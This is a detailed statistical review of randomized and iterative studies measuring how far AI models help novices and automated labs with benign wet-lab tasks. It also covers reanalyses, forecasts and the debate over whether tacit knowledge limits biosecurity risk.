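| Task | Milestone, control arm | Milestone, AI group | Success, control arm | Success, AI group | P for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | – | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
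| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

The P values come from one-sided tests, so each is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the AI group as the one observed. A value of 0.759 is typical when the AI group does slightly worse. It isn't evidence that the models hindered the novices, since two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead.

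The two groups did not differ significantly on any single task in the full sample. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the difference in cell culture came closest to significance at the usual 5% level. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But this comparison is weak because people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, and how well their work was going may have influenced that decision. Hong and colleagues also chose not to correct for testing several tasks. The simplest correction for four tasks would have required a P value below 0.0125.

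### What the milestones added

The AI group reached more milestones on three of the four later tasks, though again no difference was significant. The largest relative gap was in RNA quantification, where 14 people in the AI group and 7 in the control group reached the milestone.

The counts also show how many people went from partial to full success. In cloning, 22 people in the AI group reached the milestone and 12 of them succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 in the control group. In RNA quantification, 8 of 14 succeeded in the AI group and 5 of 7 in the control group. On both tasks, more people in the AI group reached the milestone, but a smaller share of them finished. These numbers are small enough for chance to explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, the models may have brought weaker participants to a stage that only stronger ones reached without help, rather than hindering anyone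 late in the task. In cell culture, a larger share of the AI group finished after reaching the milestone, with 53 of 58 succeeding compared with 42 of 49 in the control group.

The milestone for virus production was a poor measure of partial progress. Ten people in each group reached it, yet 14 people in the AI group succeeded at the task, so at least four succeeded without passing the supposed halfway point. One likely reason is that Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended but left the milestone unchanged. They lowered the threshold because the small quantities of DNA they had supplied limited how much virus anyone could make, and they did so before they knew who was in which group. When they later divided the task into steps, they used a marker in 5% of cells as the checkpoint instead of 25%, and the AI group was ahead at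 that point.

### Counting 22 steps

Most milestones came late in a task, so they did not distinguish someone who had nearly reached one from someone who had never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group got at least as far as each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step of cloning.

Active Site's own summary of the trial gives the figure as 16 of 17. The summary does not define the 17 steps, but the two counts agree if it covers only the three core tasks, which have five, seven and five steps, and excludes the five steps of the RNA task.

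The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. If each step were an independent coin toss, a result at least that lopsided in the AI group's favour would happen about five times in a million. However, anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having reached the first four, so a group in which more people start the task will tend to stay ahead at every later step, even if the models give no further help. The same people also attempted all four tasks, so a few capable participants could raise their group's count on each one.

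Ten of the 22 steps require no bench work. Four require a participant to report starting, three to request materials, and three to request the right materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans later recoded one of these choices from participants' notebooks. Help with starting has some value, because a person who never starts cannot succeed, but it is closer to help with planning than to help with experiments.

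To estimate the effect on progress, Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each task, let Y be the furthest step a person reached. The odds of getting to step j or beyond are

P(Y ≥ j) / P(Y < j)

The regression assumes that AI access multiplies these odds by the same factor at every step, and it estimates that factor, an odds ratio.

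The cell culture results fit this assumption well. The odds of reaching the milestone were 58 to 19 in the AI group and 49 to 27 in the control group, an odds ratio of 1.7. The odds of full success were 53 to 24 and 42 to 34, a ratio of 1.8. In cloning, however, the odds ratio was 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at full success. A single factor for the whole task would hide this possible reversal at full success, the only step that pass-fail grading counts.

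The estimated probability that the AI group tended to get further (an odds ratio above 1) ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is moderate evidence of some benefit, but it does not show that the benefit was large or would eventually have led to more completed tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish given more time, which is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to test it.

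### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also combined the pass-fail results from all five tasks. Most tasks had few successes, so each task alone gives only a rough estimate. Their pooled analysis used the results on every task to refine the estimate for each, and allowed for differences in individual skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. A "typical" task here means a new one that resembles the five in the trial, and five is a small number to generalize from.

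For the full core sequence, the pooled analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Because only nine participants finished the sequence, the estimate depends mostly on the individual tasks, where the AI group usually did better. Relying on those tasks is reasonable if models help about equally with all of them, but less so if models help with cell culture and mislead people about cloning, because anyone who fails at cloning fails the sequence even if their cell culture succeeds.

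Hong and colleagues compared several versions of the analysis by how well each predicted results left out when fitting it. Predictions were hardly better when the analysis treated the effects on different tasks as related than when it estimated each separately. The versions gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks, so the pooled estimate of about 1.4 is more trustworthy than any adjusted figure for one task.

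### Planned and unplanned analyses

Researchers who try many scoring rules after seeing the data can usually find one that shows an effect, so it matters which rules Hong and colleagues chose beforehand.

| Scoring rule | Result for the AI group | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2%, against 6.6% in the control arm | Yes, as the primary endpoint |
| Each task separately | Ahead on 4 of 5, no significant difference | Yes, for the last four tasks |
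| Milestones | Ahead on 3 of 4, no significant difference | Yes |
| Average time to success | About six days less for cell culture, no significant difference on other tasks | Yes, as exploratory |
| Pooled success rate | 1.42 times as high on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | No |
| Furthest step reached | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Not listed in the plan |

The more favourable results come mostly from the lower half of the table, partly because the rules there use more of the data and so detect smaller effects. But the researchers also had the most freedom to design those rules after the fact. Hong and colleagues call their step analysis a template for future trials, and a later trial that adopted the same steps in advance would be a much fairer test.

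### Evidence on recovery

Participants had ample opportunity to recover from failure, but the published results include little about how they did so. The clearest figures are for pipetting, where participants who succeeded needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without. In cell culture the medians were three with AI and four without, and on the other tasks both groups had a median of two.

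How many failures these counts include depends on what counted as an attempt. Success required three good rounds in cell culture and two correct molecules in cloning. If each submitted sample was an attempt, the minimum was three attempts for cell culture and two for cloning, and a typical successful participant may not have failed at all. The pipetting figures don't have this problem, and they suggest that models reduced the number of failures before success. That reduction could mean that participants made fewer mistakes or that they learned more from each one.

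The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Because the average includes people who never succeeded, part of this difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from faster work. Participants also divided their time among several tasks, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a measure of overall efficiency.

In the cloning task, the AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the request was no more likely to be correct. The chat transcripts show that models frequently recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. A novice is unlikely to notice such an error at the time.

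Participants had a good final check, since they could send in their DNA every day and get its full sequence within 24 hours. Sequencing would eventually reveal a failure they had missed at the start, but they would still have to trace it back to their original choice of materials. A model that had recommended the wrong materials may not have been much help with that.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work was probably not much harder for either group. Both also named YouTube more often than any single model as their most helpful resource. The AI group may have lost confidence because they had caught the models making mistakes. That would be a sign of good judgement,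 but a general loss of trust would not help them decide which answers to doubt.

People who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with no link, a strong positive link or a modest negative one. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because people who are stuck may ask more questions. Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success, about the same as the difference between the two groups.

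Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image and may have missed the most useful kind of help. METR's Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, thinks images may be useful for troubleshooting but says it will take more data to know. In the trial, people who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

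### Why rare success weakened the test

Hong and colleagues used simulations to choose the size of the trial. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only about 6% of all participants finished.

Because success was so rare, doubling the odds would raise the rate only from 6.6% to about 12%, or four or five more finishers in a group of 77. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for an effect close to a tripling, so the low success rate alone reduced the power from 90% to roughly 73%. With five finishers in the control arm, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant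 result.

The planning simulation assumed that the control arm would have success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. The cell culture estimate was almost exactly right, but the observed rates were only 18.4% in cloning and 11.8% in virus production. The researchers had also expected models to help most with cloning, raising the success rate to 85.5%, and to add only five percentage points in cell culture. Instead, participants with models did more than 13 points better than the control arm in cell culture and slightly worse in cloning. Models therefore appeared to help more with the task that looked harder to learn from text. Cell culture is reputed to require tacit knowledge, while much of the cloning task consists of choosing materials and comparing sequences on a screen.

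Outside experts also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI group would finish. The survey began after participants had started work, so the forecasts did not affect the choice of the trial's size. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. People who have known a technique for years may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner, although with so few virologists the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

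The trial contradicts these forecasts if uplift is expressed as a difference in rates, but not if it is expressed as a ratio. The forecasters expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which is outside the 95% confidence interval for the observed difference (a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9). They also expected the AI group's rate to be 2.25 times the control group's, which is within the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling of a novice's small chance of finishing.

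After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate, and nine raised it. They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, a slow rise compared with recent progress on troubleshooting questions. Parry and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations.

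If a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group finishing, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

### What kept errors from carrying forward

To meet the primary endpoint, a participant had to succeed at both cloning and virus production, but did not have to use the cloned DNA to produce the virus. Hong and colleagues supplied the DNA for virus production and the sample for RNA quantification, keeping the tasks' materials unrelated as a safety measure. As a result, a mistake in cloning could ruin that task but not the later ones.

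In the published counts, 23 people succeeded at virus production, but only nine finished all three core tasks. Cell culture was a prerequisite for virus production, so the other 14 must have fallen short on cloning. In a connected project, they would have had no correct DNA of their own to continue with. Ten of them were in the AI group, so its lead of 14 to 9 in virus production becomes a deficit of 4 to 5 when cloning is also counted.

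More of the AI group passed cell culture, the prerequisite for virus production, so more of them could attempt the later task. Among those who had passed, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the control group went on to produce enough virus. So about half of the AI group's relative advantage in virus production came from cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn that prerequisites, timing and participants' own choices make it impossible to isolate the effect of AI on any single task.

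Participants originally had to succeed at pipetting before attempting any other task. So many failed at first that the researchers introduced an easier milestone on the second day, and anyone who still had not reached it by day ten could move on anyway. This kept people in the trial who would otherwise have contributed no data on the later tasks, although poor pipetting could still affect their work on those tasks.

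The cloning task was also simpler than many real ones, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Connecting the tasks would probably lower the completion rate in both groups, but the trial cannot show whether it would widen or narrow the gap between them.

### Novices and trained actors

Many biosecurity specialists object that trials like this one study the wrong people. If trained people get more out of a model, as Chan and colleagues argue, they should benefit from a better model well before novices do. If developers wait until novices succeed, they may learn about the danger years late. Past cases give some support to this objection. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to an Army biodefence researcher.

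Hong and colleagues contrast their novices with trained researchers who have used AI successfully in their work. In the cloning task, for example, an experienced biologist would probably have caught many of the incorrect recommendations before using any materials, and could then have benefited from the correct ones.

One reply is that few people have both the expertise and the wish to cause mass harm, which Transformer reports is one reason biological attacks have been so rare. Untrained people far outnumber trained ones, so even a small improvement in what novices can do could matter more than a large improvement for a few experts. How much more depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack, which nobody knows.

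Another reply, from Righetti, is that the trial established a baseline. Before it, experts disagreed widely about what a novice could do with the internet alone. The virologists predicted a success rate of 30% and the superforecasters 8%, and the observed rate was 6.6%. If many more people succeed with AI in a later trial of the same tasks, evaluators can compare that result with this baseline. The baseline is rough, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. It also comes from a group in which many people were already studying biology.

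This reply justifies running novice trials but does not show that novices are the main danger, and Righetti does not claim that it does. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define for new research, and the work needs closer oversight.

Experts also differ much more from one another than beginners do. A study could account for this by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that everyone serves as their own control. This would work well for measuring speed but less well for troubleshooting, because someone who learns to recognize a fault during the first task will recognize it in the second, with or without AI.

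The distinction between novices and experts also fails if they work together. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would then need few of the manual skills that Hong and colleagues tested. Trained staff might also notice failures the novice would have missed, but an automated laboratory would return only the measurements someone had requested.

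## The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial recorded how far novices got with and without AI models, but its counts do not show why people stopped. Rodriguez and colleagues of SecureBio and RAND looked for the reasons in the AI group's records and published their reanalysis in November 2026. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that many failures that looked like poor laboratory work had begun earlier, with a choice participants made on a computer.

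### Rebuilding what participants did

Rodriguez and colleagues used the study's metadata to reconstruct a timeline for each participant. They read the chat logs for the models' advice and the notebooks for what participants had used at the bench.

The volume of such records is itself a problem. The AI group sent more than 60,000 messages over the trial, at 23 a day per participant. METR lists reviewing hundreds of pages of records as one of the challenges for future trials.

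Rodriguez and colleagues started with a single decision in the molecular cloning task. Participants had to assemble two DNA molecules from a bank of 17 pieces, most of which they did not need, and choose a method for joining them. The team picked this decision because everything later in the task depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to get it right, and the notebooks made it fairly easy to check. These are good reasons, but they also make the decision unrepresentative, since few laboratory steps suit a text-based adviser so well.

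### From 56 correct requests to 29 workable choices

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for cloning, and Hong and colleagues marked 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to produce both molecules. On these figures, the bench work was much harder than choosing materials, because 44 people seemed to have failed with the right ones.

Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified each person's decision by what they used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. By that measure, 27 people had chosen a wrong combination, including the 4 whom the trial had already marked wrong. Another 4 had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

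| Where the 77 people in the AI group ended up | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Right pieces, wrong method | Not coded | 4 |
| Workable choice, but no success | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

The apparent success rate at the bench roughly doubles, from 21% (12 of 56) to 41%, although nobody's result has changed.

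Partial success may have been even more common. Twenty-two people in the AI group reached the cloning milestone. If all of them were among the 29 who made a workable choice, about three-quarters of those 29 made at least one molecule that was nearly right. The share could be lower, because someone might have chosen correctly for one molecule and wrongly for the other.

### How a wrong choice earned credit

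The original coding gave credit for including the right pieces and did not penalize wrong ones, so someone who asked for all 17 would pass. If three pieces are needed, a person who picks three at random has a 1 in 680 chance of getting exactly those, but a person who picks ten at random has an 18% chance of including all three. The Virology Capabilities Test and LABBench2 both guard against such over-inclusive answers.

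Asking for too much can be sensible, since a novice torn between two options may as well order both. The code accurately recorded what participants asked for, but it is misleading as a record of what they decided, because they decided later, at the bench, where no one scored their choices.

If evaluators mark a sub-step too generously, the people who got it wrong count as failures at the next scored step instead. In cloning, the next steps that Hong and colleagues recorded all required a physical product, so a wrong choice on a screen looked like a lack of hands-on skill. They also counted requests for the correct materials as a step in virus production and RNA quantification, where the same gap between request and use could exist. Active Site acknowledges that individual tasks are less direct proxies for end-to-end success, although they make differences between groups easier to detect.

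Repeated attempts don't reveal the error either. Someone with a wrong combination will fail every attempt until they change it. An evaluator who sees only results can't distinguish that person from someone with the right pieces and poor technique, so the evaluator has to record what went into each attempt. Participants could also write down their intended combination before starting, which would take a minute and give the evaluator something definite to score.

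### How far the 41% can be trusted

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 59%, before accounting for bias.

The 29 are also a selected group. They ended up with the right combination, in some cases perhaps despite bad advice, and they may have been more careful or better informed than the rest. The other 31 might not have done as well at the bench even with the right pieces.

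Coding only the last attempt can also inflate the success rate at the bench. All 12 successes stay in the calculation, because succeeding required a workable combination, but failures stay in only if the person's last choice was workable. Someone who started with the right pieces, spoiled the work through poor technique, blamed the pieces and switched to wrong ones would be counted as having chosen wrongly and excluded. If 10 of the 31 excluded people had such a history, the success rate at the bench would be 12 of 39, or 31%.

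The bias could also run in the other direction. Someone who spent seven weeks on a wrong combination and corrected it in the last few days would count as a failure at the bench, even though the wrong choice had used up most of their time. Coding every attempt would show how common each kind of case was.

Taken at face value, the recoding reveals a second obstacle, making a workable choice, but hands-on skill is still an obstacle of about the same size. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 (48%) ended with a workable choice, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen well and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded. If the choices had stayed the same and nobody had failed at the bench, 29 would have succeeded.

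This one decision also cannot explain the trial's main result. Ten people in the AI group missed the primary endpoint only because of cloning. If all ten had chosen the wrong pieces, and 41% of them would have succeeded with the right ones, then four more people would have finished, for a total of eight. The AI group needed 13 for a significant lead over the control arm. This estimate leaves out any time that better advice would have freed for the other tasks.

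The 41% also comes from the AI group alone, so it cannot show whether the models helped or made things worse. Control participants had the same 17 pieces to choose from, and 14 of 76 succeeded at cloning. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relies on the original coding. If control participants ended with wrong combinations just as often, the models didn't help with this problem but didn't worsen it either. The models did worsen it if control participants chose better, since the AI group would then have been better off with a search engine. Recoding the control arm's notebooks would show which happened.

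The notebooks also record what participants used but not where the suggestion came from. Bad advice was common in the transcripts, as Hong and colleagues had already reported, but some participants may have ignored a correct answer or left out information the model needed. An evaluator would have to match the model's recommendation to the participant's choice before attributing a particular failure to the model.

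The reanalysis is not fully independent of the trial or of the wider argument. Hong and colleagues thank two of its four authors, Jon Sanders for help with the trial and Nelly Mak for comments on the manuscript. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's essay against the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but notebook entries can be ambiguous, and it would be useful for someone with no stake in the argument to recode them without knowing which participants succeeded.

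### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. In their summary illustration, a 2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also found that the older models handled low-quality prompts much worse. They suggest that trials with newer models could show greater uplift.

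The improvement is plausible because choosing the pieces means comparing sequences, which software can do exactly. Hong and colleagues had already noted that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer errors in this kind of analysis. The answer is also easy to grade without expert opinion, because only certain combinations work.

The finding about prompts matters because experts usually write the troubleshooting questions used in evaluations. If a model can also answer a novice's vague or incomplete question, its score on expert-written questions would understate how many people it could help. However, the cloning decision is an easy case, because even a novice can paste in everything the model needs as text.

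Evaluators can compare models from different years by sending each one a participant's original first message. Later messages responded to what the 2025 model had said, so they may not make sense as replies to a newer model. Evaluators can score only the first answer, have another model play the novice, or give the new model the old conversation, mistakes included, and see whether it corrects them. The last option would be the most relevant to troubleshooting, because it tests whether a model can help someone who is already taking the wrong approach.

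The choice of questions can also make newer models look better than they are. If evaluators select decisions that older models got wrong, newer models cannot do worse, so a fair comparison would include decisions that the older models got right. This decision will also be less useful for testing future models, because Rodriguez and colleagues' post gives the correct answer and developers may train on it.

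Better answers to replayed prompts do not guarantee better laboratory results, because a participant still has to believe the advice, follow it correctly and do the bench work. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, the group's success rate at cloning would have doubled to about 32%. If those who had chosen wrongly had succeeded only half as often as the 29 once they had the right materials, the group's rate would have been 24%. That is six percentage points above the control group's rate, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

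METR also asks how novices will learn to get the most out of new models. A replay cannot test this, because it reuses the questions people thought to ask in 2025.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some readers took the trial's null result as confirmation that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing dangerous work, and others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, divides the issue into two questions: whether tacit knowledge is the limiting factor, and whether AI meaningfully lowers that barrier.

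Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that practice and mentoring matter most. Written instructions have been available for decades, so a model that makes them easier to find changes little. Novices lack judgement, which develops through many small failures under an experienced mentor. A protocol may include an instruction to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample and the equipment, and a novice can damage it without knowing why. Someone in an improvised laboratory might not understand for weeks, if ever, why their cultures failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues start from the similar premise that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

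Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which by her account had about $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. Olvera attributes the failure to many separate mistakes and argues that each step might have looked correct on paper, but the specialists had no experience with them. The example shows that money and general training are not enough. It is less clear that the specialists failed for lack of muscle memory, since some of the mistakes she describes were errors of judgement that a well-informed adviser might have caught.

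In SecureBio's essay, Jia and colleagues object to treating all tacit knowledge as one barrier. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that basic laboratory skills do not, and that the simplest route to misuse requires only those skills. They write that training resources are widely available, that people can become competent within weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Olvera disagrees about the tolerance for error, describing biology as unusually unforgiving.

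These examples show that many people can learn the skills, but most students learn them from teachers in equipped laboratories, which is the apprenticeship Olvera describes. The teenagers working at home are better evidence for Jia and colleagues' argument, but nobody counts the people who tried the same thing and failed.

The Active Site trial is a more direct test because its participants had no teacher. Olvera says students sometimes need more than 50 tries to pipette properly, while Jia and colleagues estimate that such manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. In Hong and colleagues' data, half of the control arm met the pipetting standard within about three days, and half succeeded at cell culture within about 45 days. Both results favour Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But about a fifth of all participants never met the pipetting standard, and the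 test used a coloured dye, which is much less delicate than the materials Olvera has in mind.

Tacit knowledge may have become less of a barrier before chatbots arrived. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of it. Video is a likely example. Hong and colleagues, whose participants relied heavily on YouTube, suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text. The control arm could watch the same videos, so what participants learned from them did not count as uplift from AI.

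Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts with access to models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Writing a protocol takes mostly explicit knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about bench skills. AISI's finding that models outperform experts at troubleshooting is a stronger challenge to Olvera's view that troubleshooting skill comes from experience.

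The recoded cloning decision partly supports both sides. Choosing pieces of DNA on a screen is not a manual skill, and an expert could explain the right choice in a few sentences, so these failures are not evidence that bench work is beyond novices. However, 31 people ended the task with a choice that could not work. They could have had their DNA sequenced every day, but they either never got far enough to use this check or did not trace the failure to its cause. An experienced colleague reading their notebooks would probably have spotted the mistake quickly. This supports Olvera's point about mentors, but also suggests that a more reliable model could have done part of a mentor's job.

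Olvera accepts that technology could lower the barrier. Automated equipment can reproduce some of the fine adjustments that scientists make without thinking, and AI systems can comment on live video of someone's technique. She argues that such automation now exists mainly in purpose-built facilities, where experts have to recalibrate it for each new workflow.

Neither side expects a novice to learn quickly how to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They disagree about how often someone attempting a dangerous project would need to do so, and trials with harmless stand-in tasks cannot establish that. A trial could at least measure the hands-on part by giving the right pieces to a randomly chosen half of each group. If about 41% of those people succeeded, the recoding would have fairly represented bench skill. A much lower rate would suggest that the 29 were the more capable participants.

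## Models that revise experiments over several rounds

In the Active Site trial, a model received an experiment's results only if a novice reported them. OpenAI has published two studies in which skilled staff or robots ran the experiments and returned the results to the model, which then proposed the next experiments. Neither study measures uplift, because neither had a comparison group working without the model. But both gave the model repeated attempts, unlike a question that allows only one reply.

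### Five rounds with Red Queen Bio

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 tried to improve a harmless, standard procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. It succeeded if the same amount of DNA yielded more correct copies than with the unmodified procedure. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the joining step, 44 in total. Scientists tested them and put the best results into the next prompt. Apart from answering clarifying questions, they gave the model no guidance.

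The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original, averaged over three repeat experiments. The five rounds of feedback improved efficiency only 2.6-fold. Changing a different step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, improved it 36-fold. For that step, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants at once, and the scientists took the best one without returning any results to the model. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives the 79-fold figure straight after describing the exchange of results, so readers could easily credit the whole gain to feedback.

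Feedback may have contributed little even to the 2.6-fold gain. The variant that produced it came from the fifth round, but the best first-round variant, which OpenAI used to test a laboratory robot, improved efficiency 2.39-fold when people carried it out. Four rounds of feedback may therefore have added less than 10%, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

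OpenAI also plots the best result so far after each round. This curve can never fall, and with one measurement per variant it will tend to rise even if the model learns nothing. Suppose none of the 44 variants made any difference and single measurements varied around the baseline with a standard deviation of 30%. On average, the best of the first nine would look 45% better than the baseline, and the best of all 44 would look 66% better. When the scientists retested the top eight variants, many showed smaller effects than before, although the best variant's improvement replicated.

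One result suggests that GPT-5 did more than get lucky in its search. The winning variant adds two ingredients, each of which made the procedure worse when used alone, so someone who tried one change at a time would probably have rejected both. GPT-5 may have known enough about how they work to combine them. That would be evidence of knowledge and reasoning, but it would not show that the model learned from earlier rounds.

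### 36,000 reactions at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) summarises a much larger study with Ginkgo Bioworks, which has an automated laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the full account in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a harmless fluorescent protein without living cells. The goal was to lower the cost per gram. Robots combined the ingredients and measured the yield, while staff mainly prepared and loaded materials.

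The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 that another research group had achieved in 2025. The $698 comes from that group's published results, not a side-by-side test. For their final measurements, which staff made by hand, Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices and kind of tube as that group. Their six best mixtures produced protein at $422 to $470 per gram, so the improvement does not depend on a single measurement.

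It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 learning from results, because the conditions kept changing.

| Step | Plates tested | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 began with no results or examples; staff then changed some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Better starting materials, internet access, analysis software, more data and the 2025 group's paper |
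| 4 | 62 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | Experts' rubric used to select designs |

The lowest cost per gram fell at every step, and fell sharply at step 3. Smith and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to all of that step's changes together. One of those changes was giving GPT-5 the recipe it was trying to beat, although GPT-5 had already suggested some of that recipe's key ingredients. Step 5 tested twice as many plates as step 4, which by itself makes finding a lower minimum cost more likely.

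The study also includes an episode of troubleshooting. Early in the work, GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures were giving very different yields, with a typical spread of over 40% on some plates. Human staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several stock solutions, after which the median spread fell to 17%.

Only 2 of the 480 plates in the six steps had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and the plate produced no protein. But software had already rejected designs that broke its rules, and the researchers requested twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail this check. The rate of 2 in 480 therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and the filter. A novice without such a filter would have to catch the errors themselves or have attempts fail because of them.

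### Measuring learning and the use of a budget

Returning results to the model lets an evaluator measure improvement per round. The best result so far is a poor measure of this, for the reasons above. The change in the average result from one round to the next is a better measure, if every round has the same number of experiments and all other conditions stay fixed. An evaluator could also retest each round's best variant and compare the retested values. If OpenAI had done this with Red Queen Bio, readers would know what each round added.

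Models can reach similar final results at different speeds. In *Introducing leapbench*, the company Pareto compares the model that learned fastest on a task with the model that finished highest. On many tasks the two ended within 1% of each other, but the faster learner needed a median of 7 iterations and the other needed 15. A final score would not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to someone limited to eight attempts.

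Evaluators can also measure how a model uses negative results, for example by counting how often it proposes something close to a variant that has already failed, or by checking whether a failure changes its next proposal sensibly. The Red Queen Bio study was poorly suited to this because GPT-5 received only the best results of each round. Ginkgo returned the yields of poor mixtures as well as good ones, so GPT-5 could have learned from failures, but the published analysis does not measure that benefit separately.

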